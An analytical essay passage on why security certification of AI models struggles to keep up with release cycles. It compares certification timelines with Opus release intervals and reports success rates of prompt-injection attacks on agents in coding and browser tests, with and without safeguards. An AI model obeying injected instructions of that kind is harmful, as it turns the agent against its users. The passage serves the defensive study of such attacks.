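A certificate applies to one version, so it is of little use if a new version replaces that one before the laboratory has finished its evaluation. From February to July 2026, new versions of Anthropic's Opus model came out eight weeks apart on average. Anthropic published its report on Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and its report on Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, according to AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and the one for Opus 5 is dated 24 July.

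Common Criteria evaluations usually take longer than that. *Certification Report* (2026), from Spain's certification body, CCN, describes the evaluation of the part of Apple Pay that authenticates the user on one iPhone model. Apple applied on 4 February 2025, the laboratory's technical report arrived on 22 September, and the evaluation ended on 1 December. The certification report is dated 4 February 2026, exactly a year after the application, and covers only iOS 18.4. A year-long process that began when Opus 4.5 was released would have ended in November 2026, after the release of at least four newer Opus models.

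Other sources give shorter times, though some of them have an interest in doing so:

- A planning chart from the consultancy jtsec allows 27 working weeks for a project at EAL4, including the preparation of documents.
- The laboratory operator behind QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026* advertises evaluations slightly above EAL4 within four months.
- Slides from a 2020 conference, published by ENISA, put an evaluation that runs alongside development at about one month longer than the development itself.

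Only the last of these would fit into an eight-week gap.

Delay is a problem for ordinary software too. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) describes two network security products from Ivanti. The laboratory searched for known vulnerabilities in October 2023, and the US scheme certified the products on 23 February 2024. In the six weeks before certification, Ivanti disclosed five vulnerabilities, and attackers were exploiting some of them. The laboratory searched again and did limited retesting on 6 February, but Ivanti disclosed the fifth vulnerability two days later. The officials who issued the certificate didn't know about that vulnerability.

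Customers could keep using an older, certified model, but it may be less secure. In Anthropic's coding test, 7.0% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning, compared with 0.56% against Opus 5. Part of that difference may have arisen because the attacker had practised on earlier models. A laboratory also cannot assume that related models will perform similarly. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 9 of 129 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5 and in 71 against Claude Mythos 5, although both models come from the same company.

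#### Shorter and repeated evaluations

The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, already offer quicker certification schemes, in which the laboratory has a fixed amount of time and concentrates on the parts that matter most for security (ANSSI and BSI, 2022). A fixed period would make the delay predictable, but the laboratory would still have to start again for each new model. BSI normally limits re-certification of ordinary products to the modified parts and their interfaces, but retraining may change every part of a model.

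Automated tests are easier to repeat. Once a laboratory has a set of scenarios and a checker, it can run them on every release before customers get it, which no laboratory could do with artificial fingers. The laboratory then has up-to-date error rates for known attacks again. Searching for new attacks still takes skilled people, and a faster release schedule reduces their time more than any other part of the evaluation.

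The other option is to evaluate the safeguards and let the model behind them change. Anthropic's browser test offers some support for this. The strongest set of safeguards it tested checks what an agent reads and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without any safeguards, attackers succeeded in 7 to 81 of the 129 scenarios, depending on the model and whether extended reasoning was on. With the strongest set, they succeeded in at most one, whichever model was running. If results like these held up against new attackers, a laboratory could certify the safeguards once and only spot-check each new model.

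The results were less encouraging in the coding test, where Anthropic added only the first kind of safeguard, which inspects what the agent reads. With extended reasoning on, attackers still succeeded in 15 of 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8 but only 4 against Opus 5, so the result depended heavily on the model. A safeguard that checks a model's output or proposed actions also receives different input whenever the model changes. Evaluating safeguards therefore restores the condition only if tests with several models give nearly the same result.
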